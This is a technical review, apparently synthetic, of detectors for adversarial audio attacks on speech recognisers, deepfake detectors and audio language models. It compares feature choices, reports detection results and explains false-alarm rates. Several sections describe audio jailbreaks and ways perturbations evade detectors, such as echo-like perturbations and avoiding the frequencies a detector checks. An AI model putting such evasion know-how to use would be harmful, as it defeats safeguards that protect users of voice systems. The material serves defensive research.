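# Detecting adversarial audio from waveforms and Mel spectrograms: accuracy, cost and sensitivity to noise

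## What is adversarial audio, and what does a detector look at?

Adversarial audio is sound that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, or one the attacker chose, while a person listening notices little. The model under attack, called the victim model, may be a speech recogniser (which turns speech into text), a system that checks a speaker's identity, or any other model that takes sound as input. The difference between the altered sound and the original is called the perturbation. Detectors examine the sound for signs of tampering so that an operator can block a suspicious recording before the victim model's output has any effect.

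*Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a patient who asks a voice system for medical help. An attacker adds faint noise to the speech, and the system transcribes it as a message that all is well. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls any input an "adversarial example" if it closely resembles an original but changes a model's prediction to one the attacker wants. NIST lists audio systems among those that attackers have already targeted.

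A non-targeted attack succeeds when the victim model gives any wrong output. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives one particular wrong output, such as the command "open all doors". In *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out that targeted attacks are generally harder to build. In *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, Nielsen and Tan (2022) regard them as the most dangerous attacks because they let an attacker decide what a voice assistant does next. Both studies use only targeted attacks.

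### How small the perturbation is

Write x for the original sound, as a list of samples, and δ for the perturbation, so that the victim model receives x + δ. The attacker usually caps the largest change to any single sample at a small number ε:

max |δ| ≤ ε

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, scale their samples to lie between −1 and 1. An ε of 0.005, for example, would then limit the change in each sample to 0.5% of the largest possible amplitude. Other attacks limit the total energy of the perturbation δ, or look for the smallest δ that still works. These are all proxies for what a listener would notice. Some attacks instead use a model of human hearing to keep δ quiet enough for the speech to mask it.

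Listeners can sometimes hear adversarial perturbations, although these are usually called "imperceptible". *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) gave an early demonstration against a model that classifies speech. Its targeted attacks succeeded 87% of the time, and in a listening study the added noise left 89% of listeners' perception of the clips unchanged. When Samizade and colleagues played a recording of the word "yes", altered so that a model would output "right", they still heard "yes" clearly, but with low noise in the background. An altered recording may sound slightly worse than the original, but someone without the original to compare would have little reason to suspect an attack.

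### Deepfakes and spoken requests are different problems

A voice deepfake is synthetic or converted speech that imitates a real person. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 case in which fraudsters cloned the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded an energy executive in Britain to transfer €220,000. The fraud fooled a human listener and required no perturbation tuned to a model. According to the survey, adversarial perturbations work when the attacker has full access to the victim model but often fail when played through a loudspeaker in a room. It also reports that deepfakes need no access to a model and routinely fool both machines and people.

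Kayhan and Yan study an attacker who combines the two by adding a perturbation to a deepfake so that a deepfake detector accepts it as genuine speech. The deepfake detector is then the victim model, and a detector of adversarial audio has to protect it. Because this second detector looks for perturbations rather than fake speech, Kayhan and Yan class an unaltered deepfake as benign.

Audio language models, which take sound as input and answer in text or speech, sometimes comply with harmful requests spoken in an ordinary voice. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) places these requests in the "semantic" layer of its taxonomy of attacks, where the danger lies in the words. It places adversarial perturbations in the "signal" layer, where the attacker optimises the waveform against a model and usually leaves the words unchanged. A transcript filter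 can catch a plainly spoken request, but a detector that searches the signal for perturbations has none to find.

### From waveform to cepstral features

A digital recording is a waveform, a sequence of sound-pressure samples. Samizade et al. and Nielsen and Tan both use data sampled at 16 kHz. At that rate, one second of speech is a list of 16,000 numbers, which can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Some detectors work on this list directly, but many first convert it into a more compact description. Nielsen and Tan's procedure is typical.

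They cut the waveform into frames of 32 milliseconds, or 512 samples, and start a new frame every 16 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap by half. One second contains 61 complete frames. Speech changes little within 32 milliseconds, so each frame can reasonably be described by its mix of frequencies. A Fourier transform computes this mix, and the squared size of each component gives the power spectrum. For 512 samples, the spectrum has 257 values spaced 31.25 Hz apart, from 0 to 8,000 Hz. It omits phase, the relative timing of the components. Methods that later turn a modified spectrum back into sound, such as those of Kayhan and Yan, store the phase separately.

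Next comes a filter bank, which adds up the power in a set of overlapping triangular bands. Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and the Mel scale imitates this. Nielsen and Tan compute it as

Mel(f) = 1125 ln(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in hertz and ln the natural logarithm. The formula places 1,000 Hz at about 998 on the scale and 8,000 Hz at about 2,835, so the top seven-eighths of the frequency range take up only about two-thirds of the scale. Bands of equal width in Mel are therefore very unequal in hertz. With 20 bands between 0 and 8,000 Hz, the lowest runs from 0 to about 190 Hz and the highest from about 6,140 to 8,000 Hz, nearly ten times as wide.

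The next step is to take the logarithm of each band's energy. Doubling a band's energy raises its logarithm by the same amount whether the band is quiet or loud, so a faint perturbation can considerably change the value for a band with hardly any speech. Placing the 20 log energies of each frame beside those of the next produces a Mel spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other.

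A discrete cosine transform then converts each frame's 20 log energies into 20 coefficients, called cepstral features. The first coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum and the later ones its finer ripples. For one second of speech, 61 × 20 = 1,220 coefficients replace 16,000 samples. Nielsen and Tan's detector takes 512-millisecond blocks, each an array of 31 frames by 20 coefficients.

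Most of the reduction happens in the filter bank. The highest Mel band merges about 60 values of the power spectrum into one, so a narrow disturbance at 7,000 Hz blends with the frequencies around it. (An inverse filter bank, flipped in frequency, puts the narrow bands at the top instead.) However, speech recognisers commonly extract features before they decode any words, and Mel cepstral features are probably the most popular choice, according to Huynh and colleagues. If the victim model uses these features, a perturbation that changes the transcript must change them too. A detector with the same features then has some evidence of the attack in its input, though that evidence may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in speech.

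### Measuring noise in decibels

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of a wanted signal with the power of the noise that accompanies it:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

The signal-to-noise ratio is measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong, at 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at 20 dB it has a hundred times the power. Each step of 5 dB changes the power ratio by a factor of about 3.2. Nielsen and Tan mixed their recordings with noise from places such as a cafeteria, a kitchen and a bus at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB. They measured the speech level only where someone was speaking, because including pauses would have lowered the average.

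Researchers apply the same scale to the perturbation, treating it as the noise. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, attacked four types of speech recogniser, including OpenAI's Whisper, and report ratios from about 11 to 33 dB. These ratios are segmental: they are computed for each short frame and then averaged, which matches human hearing more closely than one ratio for the whole recording. Several of the attacks on Whisper were near 26 dB, where the speech has about 400 times the power of the perturbation. If the same speech also contains background noise at 10 dB, that noise has roughly 40 times the power of the perturbation the detector has to pick out. The figure is approximate because segmental and whole-recording ratios differ somewhat.

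### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, and can calculate how a small change in the sound will shift that output. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and can at most submit sounds and observe the results. NIST also recognises grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. More access tends to allow quieter perturbations. Samizade and colleagues quote 99% similarity between original and altered recordings for a white-box method used against Baidu's DeepSpeech recogniser, and 85% for a black-box method used against a classifier of single spoken commands, although the victim models and recordings also differ.

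An adaptive attacker also knows the detector and designs the sound to pass it. Definitions differ on whether a "white-box" attacker has this knowledge. NIST defines a white-box attacker as someone with full knowledge of the system, which is broad enough to include its defences. Nielsen and Tan mean only access to the victim model's parameters. Kayhan and Yan assume a white-box attacker who is unaware of the defence, and test an adaptive one separately. A good result "against white-box attacks" may therefore come from recordings made without knowledge of the detector. Pizarro and colleagues hold that every detection method they review remains vulnerable to adaptive attackers, who can account for the detector's test when they design the perturbation.

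### How to score a detector

A detector usually gives each sound a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which a sound counts as adversarial. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless recordings. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sounds that the detector flags. When attacks are rare, even a low rate can mean that most flagged sounds are harmless. For example, if a voice service receives 10,000 harmless commands a day, a false positive rate of 1% produces 100 false alarms. If the service also receives ten attacks that day and the detector catches them all, 10 of the 110 flagged commands are attacks.

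AUC, or "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial sound gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. For example, 20 adversarial and 50 benign recordings make 1,000 pairs, and if the adversarial recording scores higher in 930 of them, the AUC is 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

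AUC covers every threshold, including ones no operator would choose, so a detector with a high AUC may still catch few attacks at a tolerable false positive rate. Samizade and colleagues report accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, which depends on the threshold and the mix of recordings. Half of the recordings in their data sets are adversarial, probably a far higher share than most voice services receive.

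### Two kinds of detector

Developers can also defend a victim model by retraining it to resist attacks. Detection leaves the model as it is, so it suits an owner who has bought a recogniser and cannot change it.

A trained detector is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate benign from adversarial audio. Samizade and colleagues used a small convolutional neural network, which slides learned filters across the array of cepstral features. A comparison detector alters or rebuilds the sound, runs the victim model on both versions and flags the sound if the output changes too much. Kayhan and Yan do this with light purification, in which a generative model rebuilds the sound to remove any perturbation.

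The first kind must be trained on examples of attacks, and the second must run the victim model at least one extra time for each recording. Much of the evidence on both comes from speech recognisers of 2018 to 2022, with newer tests on Whisper and on deepfake detectors from 2026. Anyone deciding whether to install such a detector mainly needs to know how accurate it is, particularly on attacks its designers did not try, how much computation it adds, and how background noise affects its accuracy and the evidence behind its decisions.

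## What traces do attacks leave in a sound signal?

An attacker has to change the victim model's output while keeping the perturbation small. These requirements don't determine where in the sound the perturbation goes, but in many altered recordings some of it falls at high frequencies and in pauses, where speech is weak and even a faint disturbance can be measurable.

### High frequencies

Nielsen and Tan compared the original version of the sentence "I don't know you from Adam" with one altered by a white-box attack. They computed a long-term average spectrum for each, which shows how much energy the whole recording has at each frequency. They also subtracted one spectrogram from the other frame by frame and averaged the size of the differences. The perturbation was larger relative to the speech at high frequencies, because the speech had far less energy there than at low frequencies.

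Suppose, for example, that the speech in one frame has a power of 10,000 units in a low band and 10 units in a high band, and that the perturbation adds 10 units to each. The power in the low band rises by 0.1%, or about 0.004 dB, while the power in the high band doubles, a rise of 3 dB. After the logarithm, the change is about 700 times as large in the high band as in the low band.

The spectra come from a single sentence, and Nielsen and Tan had the original recording to subtract. A detector has to work from the received recording alone, based on whether its high-frequency energy is unusual for speech. Consonants such as "s" and "f" and the hiss of a cheap microphone also have a lot of energy at high frequencies. Nielsen and Tan therefore used the spectra only to form the hypothesis that detectors would benefit from finer resolution at high frequencies, which they then tested with classifiers.

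### Pauses

Pauses contain no speech to mask the perturbation. Nielsen and Tan separated their white-box recordings into speech and non-speech parts, then trained and tested detectors on equal amounts of each. With Mel cepstral features, the AUC was 0.97 for non-speech and 0.83 for speech. Even a detector trained only on speech did better on non-speech, with an AUC of 0.94. This suggests that the perturbation has similar features in both parts but is easier to detect when nobody is talking.

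Newer attacks can leave the same trace. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make speech recognisers more robust, measured about four hours of altered Polish speech. The signal-to-noise ratio was at least 27 dB, meaning the speech had at least about 500 times the power of the perturbation. The perturbation's energy typically varied by only about 5% of its average from frame to frame, so it resembled a steady background hiss. The speech remained almost perfectly intelligible by a standard measure, but it scored 3.0 on a standard quality scale with a maximum of 4.5, mainly because the hiss continued through the silences between words.

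Capping the largest change to any one sample tends to leave a steady hiss, because the cap allows as much change in a silence as in a loud vowel. In a quiet recording, with room noise 40 dB below the speech, a hiss 27 dB below the speech has about 20 times the power of the noise, so the attack is detectable in the pauses. If the room noise is only 20 dB below the speech, the noise has five times the power of the hiss.

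Attackers can also avoid perturbing the pauses. Nafez and colleagues tested their defence against several attacks, including SAGO, which concentrates the perturbation where someone is speaking. A detector that relied on pauses would have much less to detect in such a recording.

### How a Mel spectrogram blurs the high frequencies

*Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) states that converting a waveform to the Mel domain is lossy but keeps the core information that speech tasks need. Much of the loss is at high frequencies, and the Mel scale formula shows how much.

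Each triangular band starts at the peak of the band below it and ends at the peak of the band above. A bank of 20 bands therefore has 22 edge frequencies, counting both ends of the range, with 21 equal steps between them on the Mel scale. Since 8,000 Hz lies at about 2,835 on that scale, each step is

2,835 / 21 = 135 mel

The inverse of the Mel formula converts a position m on the scale back to hertz:

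f = 700 (e^(m/1125) − 1)

Each step of 135 mel thus multiplies the quantity f + 700 by e^(135/1125), or about 1.1275. The lowest step starts at 0 Hz, where f + 700 is 700, and the highest ends at 8,000 Hz, where it is 8,700:

lowest step = 700 × (1.1275 − 1) ≈ 89 Hz

highest step = 8,700 × (1 − 1/1.1275) ≈ 984 Hz

The band edges are about 11 times as far apart at the highest frequencies as at the lowest. Only five of the 20 bands peak above 4,000 Hz, so the upper half of the frequency range gets a quarter of the measurements.

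This obscures narrow disturbances most. If every value in a stretch of spectrum has a power of 1 and 10 is added to the single value near 7,060 Hz, that value becomes 11 times as strong as its neighbours. The top Mel band, however, combines it with nearly 60 others, so the band's total rises by only about a third, which a slightly louder "s" could also cause.

A perturbation that covers the whole band evenly loses less. It raises the energy of wide and narrow bands by the same proportion, so the increase remains visible and only its finer shape disappears. The top of the range is an exception. Energy close to 8,000 Hz hardly counts, because the last triangle falls from its peak at about 7,016 Hz to zero at 8,000 Hz and no further band covers the gap.

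### Inverse filter banks

In an inverse filter bank, the Mel edge at f hertz moves to 8,000 − f, which puts the 89 Hz steps at the top and the 984 Hz steps at the bottom. The later calculations stay the same. Nielsen and Tan also tried a linear filter bank, whose edges are equally spaced in hertz. With 20 bands between 0 and 8,000 Hz, the three compare as follows:

| Filter bank | Lowest step | Highest step | Bands that peak above 4,000 Hz |
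|---|---|---|---|
| Mel | 89 Hz | 984 Hz | 5 |
| Linear | 381 Hz | 381 Hz | 10 |
| Inverse Mel | 984 Hz | 89 Hz | 15 |

In the example above, the disturbance near 7,060 Hz would fall mainly in an inverse band about 390 Hz wide. That band combines only about 12 values, so its total would rise to about two and a half times its former level, while the Mel band's total would rise by a third.

The idea came from research on synthetic speech. *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy* (2016) describes inverse Mel features as one of the feature types for telling synthetic speech from real speech. Nielsen and Tan also cite earlier work on voice spoofing in which filter banks spaced densely at high frequencies were more effective. In their own tests on clean audio, inverse Mel features gave better detection than ordinary ones.

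Inverting the Mel filter bank gives it coarse resolution at low frequencies instead of high ones. Its lowest band is nearly 1,900 Hz wide, and that band's triangular weighting falls to zero at 0 Hz. A perturbation confined to a narrow region below 1,000 Hz would blend with strong speech, and the inverse filter bank would capture it in less detail than a Mel filter bank would.

### Recent attacks on audio language models

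Nielsen and Tan's recordings came from attacks on DeepSpeech and on a classifier of single spoken commands. Later attacks on audio language models also change the high frequencies, but they change much of the rest of the spectrum too.

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) examines harmless spoken sentences, such as "How's the weather today?", altered so that a model gives a harmful answer. In Mel spectrograms, the altered recordings keep the broad structure of the originals, and the differences are spread over many frequency bands rather than concentrated in a narrow range. This finding comes from a visual comparison of a few recordings. The perturbations were also large, up to 20% of full amplitude, and caused noticeable distortion, although listeners could still identify the sentences. Quieter attacks may not show the same spread.

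The same study offers a rough test of how much the attacks depended on high frequencies. Reducing a recording to 8,000 samples a second removes everything above 4,000 Hz. On a set of 23 harmful requests, this cut the attack success rate from 87% to 13% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 78% to 17% for the larger Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For Phi-4-Multimodal, the rate fell only from 70% to 44%, so most of the successful attacks on that model needed only the lower half of the spectrum.

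Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, looked more closely at one attack, AdvWave-P, on the model Qwen2-Audio. They used 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech. A language model that served as judge counted 0.8% of the unaltered recordings as successful attacks, and 77% of the altered ones. The researchers then removed one frequency region at a time from the perturbation, left the speech itself intact, and measured the success rate again:

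| Region removed from the perturbation | Share of the perturbation's energy | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 Hz | 10% | 24% |
| 382–725 Hz | 9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 11% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 15% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 15% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24% | 5% |

The top region looks the most important, since removing it left the attack with a success rate of only 5%. It also held the most perturbation energy, and ranking the regions by energy gave almost the same order as ranking them by effect (rank correlation 0.95, where 1 means identical order). The regions were equally wide on the Mel scale, so the top one was by far the widest in hertz. It covered about 30% of the frequency range and held 24% of the energy, whereas the frequencies below 1,000 Hz covered an eighth of the range and held 23%.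 This perturbation was therefore stronger per hertz at low frequencies. High frequencies may still be a good place to look for it, because speech is much weaker there.

Other ways of dividing the spectrum further weakened the case for a special region. With eight regions of equal energy, removing any one of them left a success rate between 7% and 16%. With 16 such regions, removing a narrow one at 7,520–7,960 Hz caused the largest drop, to 10%. Chen, Kim and colleagues had no matched comparison for that result and regard it as unresolved. They could not check the pattern on a second model, LLaMA-Omni, because 41% of the unaltered requests already counted as successes on that model.

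Removing part of a finished perturbation shows how fragile it is, but not which frequencies an attacker has to use. In a small trial with 20 requests, the researchers optimised new perturbations limited to a random selection of about half the frequencies. These succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% when all frequencies were available. An attacker who expects a detector to check particular frequencies may therefore be able to use others.

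The audit also tested how well the share of a recording's energy at high frequencies identifies the attack. This measure separated clean from adversarial recordings with an AUC of 0.92, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the benign recordings had ordinary noise or the effects of MP3 or Opus compression. Much of what the measure picked up was thus a general sign of degraded sound. A classifier trained on 80 Mel band energies reached an AUC of 0.999 on the same harder comparison. A Mel spectrogram can evidently hold enough evidence for a detector trained on the attack, particularly with more than 20 bands. By Nielsen and Tan's formula, using 80 bands would reduce the step between the highest bands from 984 to about 270 Hz. The result covers 50 requests and a single attack.

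### Perturbations that resemble ordinary sound

Traces at high frequencies or in pauses are a side effect of how an attacker limits the perturbation. They can disappear if the attacker uses different limits or represents the sound differently during the attack. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) compared two perturbations with the same signal-to-noise ratio. An ordinary waveform perturbation had 70.1% of its energy below 4,000 Hz, while one designed to survive audio compression had 88.4% there. The second therefore had less than half as much energy as the first in the upper range, where an inverse filter bank has most of its bands.

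An attack can also change the Mel spectrogram as a whole very little. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), a study of attacks on speech recognisers, gives an example in which the clean and altered spectrograms have a correlation of 0.9733. This is one recording, and a high correlation is weaker evidence of concealment than it may appear, because it depends largely on the strong regions of speech. A detector could still use a small but consistent change in the weak regions.

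Reverberation poses a harder problem. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues compared perturbations shaped like the echo of a room with two kinds that an attacker simply adds to the waveform. One additive kind had a cap on the largest change to any sample, and the other a penalty on total energy. The tests used speech, other sounds and music, with five audio language models. These were the average results for speech:

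| Perturbation | Signal-to-noise ratio | Signal power relative to perturbation | Speech quality score (up to 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, capped per sample | 9.9 dB | 10 times | 1.18 |
| Additive, penalty on total energy | 22.2 dB | 164 times | 2.23 |
| Shaped like reverberation | 29.3 dB | 845 times | 3.16 |

The additive perturbations left irregular patches of high energy in the spectrum, which listeners may hear as electronic noise. The spectrum of the reverberation-like recordings was much cleaner and closely resembled that of speech with natural echo. Echo consists of delayed, filtered copies of the speech, so it is weak at frequencies where the speech is weak, and it fades during pauses as listeners would expect. It therefore need not look suspicious at those frequencies or during pauses, where a steady hiss stands out.

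The comparison of signal-to-noise ratios favours the reverberation-like perturbations because Chen, Wang and colleagues measured them against a version of the original that already had natural echo, but measured the additive ones against the original itself. The 29.3 dB figure for the reverberation-like perturbations therefore leaves out the difference between the dry recording and the echoing one. Someone who knew the dry recording would notice a larger change than the one measured. A detector that receives only the altered recording cannot make that comparison and has to distinguish the attack from the echo of an ordinary room.

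## How well do trained classifiers spot attacks in clean audio?

On clean recordings, a small neural network can separate adversarial from benign audio almost perfectly if it was trained on the same type of attack. On other attacks, its accuracy ranges from fairly good to no better than chance. Samizade and colleagues found both results in 2019. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of risks to robots and other physical systems, still lists their detector among the defences for speech recognisers.

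### How the 2019 detector works

The detector first converts a recording into an array of Mel cepstral coefficients, 40 for each frame. The network takes inputs of a fixed size, so Samizade and colleagues padded every recording with zeros to 698 frames, the length of the longest one.

Three convolutional layers, with 64, 64 and 32 filters, then process the array. Each filter spans two steps along each axis, and each layer records how strongly every patch of its input matches each filter. Filters this small respond to changes between neighbouring frames and coefficients, where the researchers expected a faint perturbation to show. Pooling steps shrink the array by keeping only the largest value in each small group. A further layer of 128 units combines the remaining values, and two outputs give the probabilities that the recording is benign or adversarial.

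Samizade and colleagues built two data sets to train and test the network. For the white-box set, they attacked the DeepSpeech recogniser with the Carlini and Wagner method, which uses the model's gradients to adjust the sound step by step. They took 100 recordings in each of three length groups (1–2, 3–4 and 6–7 seconds) and altered each one three times, each time to make DeepSpeech transcribe a different sentence. This produced 900 attacks, and they added 900 benign recordings from other source files.

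For the black-box set, the researchers attacked a classifier of single spoken commands with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm. The algorithm tries many random changes to the sound, then keeps and recombines those that bring the classifier's output closer to the target. The researchers took 20 recordings of each of ten commands and altered each recording to pass for each of the other nine commands, which gave 10 × 20 × 9 = 1,800 attacks. They added 1,800 benign recordings.

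Three quarters of each set served for training and the rest for testing. No source recording of an attack appeared in both parts, so the network could not succeed by remembering particular recordings. These are the average results of ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Attacks in training | Attacks in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | 99.3% ± 0.6 |
| Black-box | Black-box | 98.4% ± 0.9 |
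| White-box | Black-box | 82.1% ± 1.5 |
| Black-box | White-box | 48.8% ± 1.9 |
| Both | White-box | 95.5% ± 1.8 |
| Both | Black-box | 96.4% ± 1.1 |

On known attacks, detectors specialised for one attack type made about three mistakes in 450 white-box test recordings and 14 in 900 black-box ones. A single detector trained on both types handled both, but its error rate was more than six times as high on white-box recordings and more than twice as high on black-box ones.

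In their survey, Huynh and colleagues report this detector's accuracy as about 100% but omit the results on unknown attacks. They do warn that such classifiers need separate training for each threat, which takes time and memory.

### Why 48.8% is no better than chance

Half of the test recordings were adversarial, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. The confidence interval, from 46.8% to 50.7%, includes that figure. A detector that gave every recording the same label, whether benign or adversarial, would also score 50%.

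A detector with an accuracy near 50% may still have learned something useful. Its scores might rank the recordings well even though its threshold is in the wrong place, and the AUC would show this. When Nielsen and Tan later repeated this test with Mel features and a similar network, the AUC was 0.527, so the ranking was also close to random.

Samizade and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the perturbations. White-box perturbations are very small but have distinctive patterns, while black-box ones are larger but look more like ordinary noise. A network trained only on black-box attacks may therefore learn to detect a kind of noise that white-box recordings don't contain.

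The recordings also differed in length. The black-box set consisted of single commands about one second long, which filled only about a seventh of the padded array and left the rest almost entirely zeros. A network trained on them was then tested on sentences of up to seven seconds. Padding can't fully explain the poor transfer, though, because Nielsen and Tan cut all their recordings into blocks of equal length and still found transfer close to chance with Mel features.

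The detector remained accurate on new target sentences. When Samizade and colleagues trained it on white-box attacks with two of the three target sentences and tested it on the third, accuracy was between 99.3% and 99.8%. The network had evidently learned traces of the attack method that did not depend on the target words. *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2021) treats detecting attacks missing from the training data as a separate task. The word "unseen" could describe a test with new sentences, speakers or recordings, or a test with a new attack method, which is much harder.

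### What better features changed

Nielsen and Tan used the same two kinds of attack and nearly the same network, but changed its input. They compared the Mel, inverse Mel and linear filter banks with a Gammatone bank, which imitates the ear's response with smooth curves instead of triangles, and its inverse. The detector judged blocks of 512 milliseconds instead of whole recordings. These are the average AUCs from five runs:

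| Training → testing | Mel | Inverse Mel | Gammatone | Inverse Gammatone | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box → white-box | 0.941 | 0.980 | 0.915 | 0.981 | 0.961 |
| Black-box → black-box | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| White-box → black-box | 0.576 | 0.946 | 0.694 | 0.932 | 0.692 |
| Black-box → white-box | 0.527 | 0.672 | 0.528 | 0.676 | 0.625 |
| Both → both | 0.966 | 0.989 | 0.948 | 0.986 | 0.979 |

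For known white-box attacks, switching from Mel to inverse Mel features reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 5.9% to 2.0%. The switch had a far larger effect when a detector trained on white-box attacks was tested on black-box attacks. That detector was barely better than guessing with Mel features, but ranked 94.6% of pairs correctly with inverse Mel features. Both inverse filter banks gave similar results, which suggests that finer resolution at high frequencies matters more than the exact shape of the bands.

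Networks trained on black-box attacks still transferred poorly to white-box attacks. With inverse Mel features, the AUC averaged 0.672 and varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.091). The better features gave the network more evidence, but it did not learn from black-box attacks which part of that evidence to use for white-box attacks. Training on both types solved the problem for these two methods, but this result does not show how the network would perform on a third.

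The Mel results also cast doubt on the 82.1% accuracy that Samizade and colleagues reported for transfer from white-box to black-box attacks. On balanced data, 82% accuracy implies an AUC of at least 0.64, but Nielsen and Tan found an AUC of only 0.576. However, they used 20 coefficients per frame instead of 40 and judged half-second blocks, which contain less evidence than whole recordings. Good transfer with Mel features therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

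Nielsen and Tan did not combine the scores of separate blocks into a verdict on a whole recording, and the method of combining them would affect the error rates. A six-second recording contains 11 complete blocks. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of benign blocks, and an operator rejects every recording with at least one flagged block, the share of benign recordings rejected could reach

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 20%

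This assumes that errors in different blocks are independent. Averaging the scores first would probably avoid many of these false alarms and might also detect more attacks than using a single block.

The two studies disagree about which attacks are easier to detect. Samizade and colleagues had slightly higher accuracy on white-box attacks, whereas Nielsen and Tan had higher AUCs on black-box attacks, perhaps because those are more audible. Input length may partly explain the disagreement, since a whole white-box recording usually includes some pauses, but a half-second block may contain only speech.

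### Speech and pauses

Nielsen and Tan's comparison of speech and pauses covered inverse Mel features too. With these, the advantage of pauses was much smaller than with Mel features:

| Training → testing | Mel | Inverse Mel |
|---|---|---|
| Non-speech → non-speech | 0.970 | 0.993 |
| Speech → speech | 0.833 | 0.944 |
| Non-speech → speech | 0.724 | 0.823 |
| Speech → non-speech | 0.937 | 0.987 |
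| Both → non-speech | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Both → speech | 0.903 | 0.975 |

A detector trained only on pauses did poorly on speech, presumably because it was never trained to separate a perturbation from a voice. Training on both pauses and speech gave the best results on each.

A detection method for speaker recognition, described in *NCCR* (2025), relies on the same traces in pauses and at high frequencies.

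The results for speech matter because Samizade and colleagues selected white-box source recordings with more than 68% speech, and because an attacker can leave the pauses unaltered. A detector with inverse Mel features would then still have an AUC of about 0.94 to 0.98, provided that the perturbation within the speech kept its usual form. An attacker who moved all of the perturbation into the speech might well change that form.

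### When attacks are rare

Three numbers determine how many of a detector's alarms are correct. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches and f its false positive rate. Then

share of alarms that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a detector catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of benign inputs, which is 98% accuracy on a balanced test set. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a million inputs contain 100 attacks and 999,900 benign recordings. The detector catches 98 of the attacks and raises 19,998 false alarms, so only about 0.5% of its 20,096 alarms are correct.

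Accuracy doesn't show how many alarms are false. The detector is still right about 98% of the time, while one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. Whether an operator can accept so many false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking 2% of users to repeat a command may be tolerable, but sending 20,000 recordings to human reviewers to find 98 attacks probably isn't.

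For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. The test sets of Samizade and colleagues are too small to show such a rate, with about 225 benign recordings in the white-box set and 450 in the black-box set. Even if a detector flagged none of 450 benign recordings, its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.7% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, only about 1.4% of alarms would be correct. To demonstrate a rate below one in 10,000, a researcher would need to get no false alarms on about 30,000 benign recordings that resemble the sound the service receives.

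### Detectors trained since 2025

Newer detectors often replace cepstral features with the internal representations of large speech models. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) uses two such models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, which learn from unlabelled speech. Each of a model's 12 layers represents a short frame of sound as 768 numbers, or a point in 768-dimensional space.

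The researchers measured how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a flat surface, and increases it even more in higher dimensions. Perturbations usually increased this "local intrinsic dimensionality", most distinctively in the early layers. Averaging it within each layer gives 12 numbers per recording, and a logistic regression turns a weighted sum of them into a probability that the recording is adversarial.

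The test applied non-targeted attacks to 918 audiobook recordings. The benign examples contained ordinary disturbances (steady noise, background chatter or a second speaker) at the same signal-to-noise ratio as the attack. This is a harder comparison than one with clean benign speech, because a detector can't succeed merely by noticing that a recording is degraded. For one attack on WavLM, designed to spoil its transcripts, the results were:

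| Signal-to-noise ratio | AUC | False positive rate when catching 95% of attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 dB | 1.00 | 1% | 80% |
| 20 dB | 0.97 | 20% | 28% |
| 30 dB | 0.92 | 43% | 4% |
| 40 dB | 0.87 | 60% | 1% |

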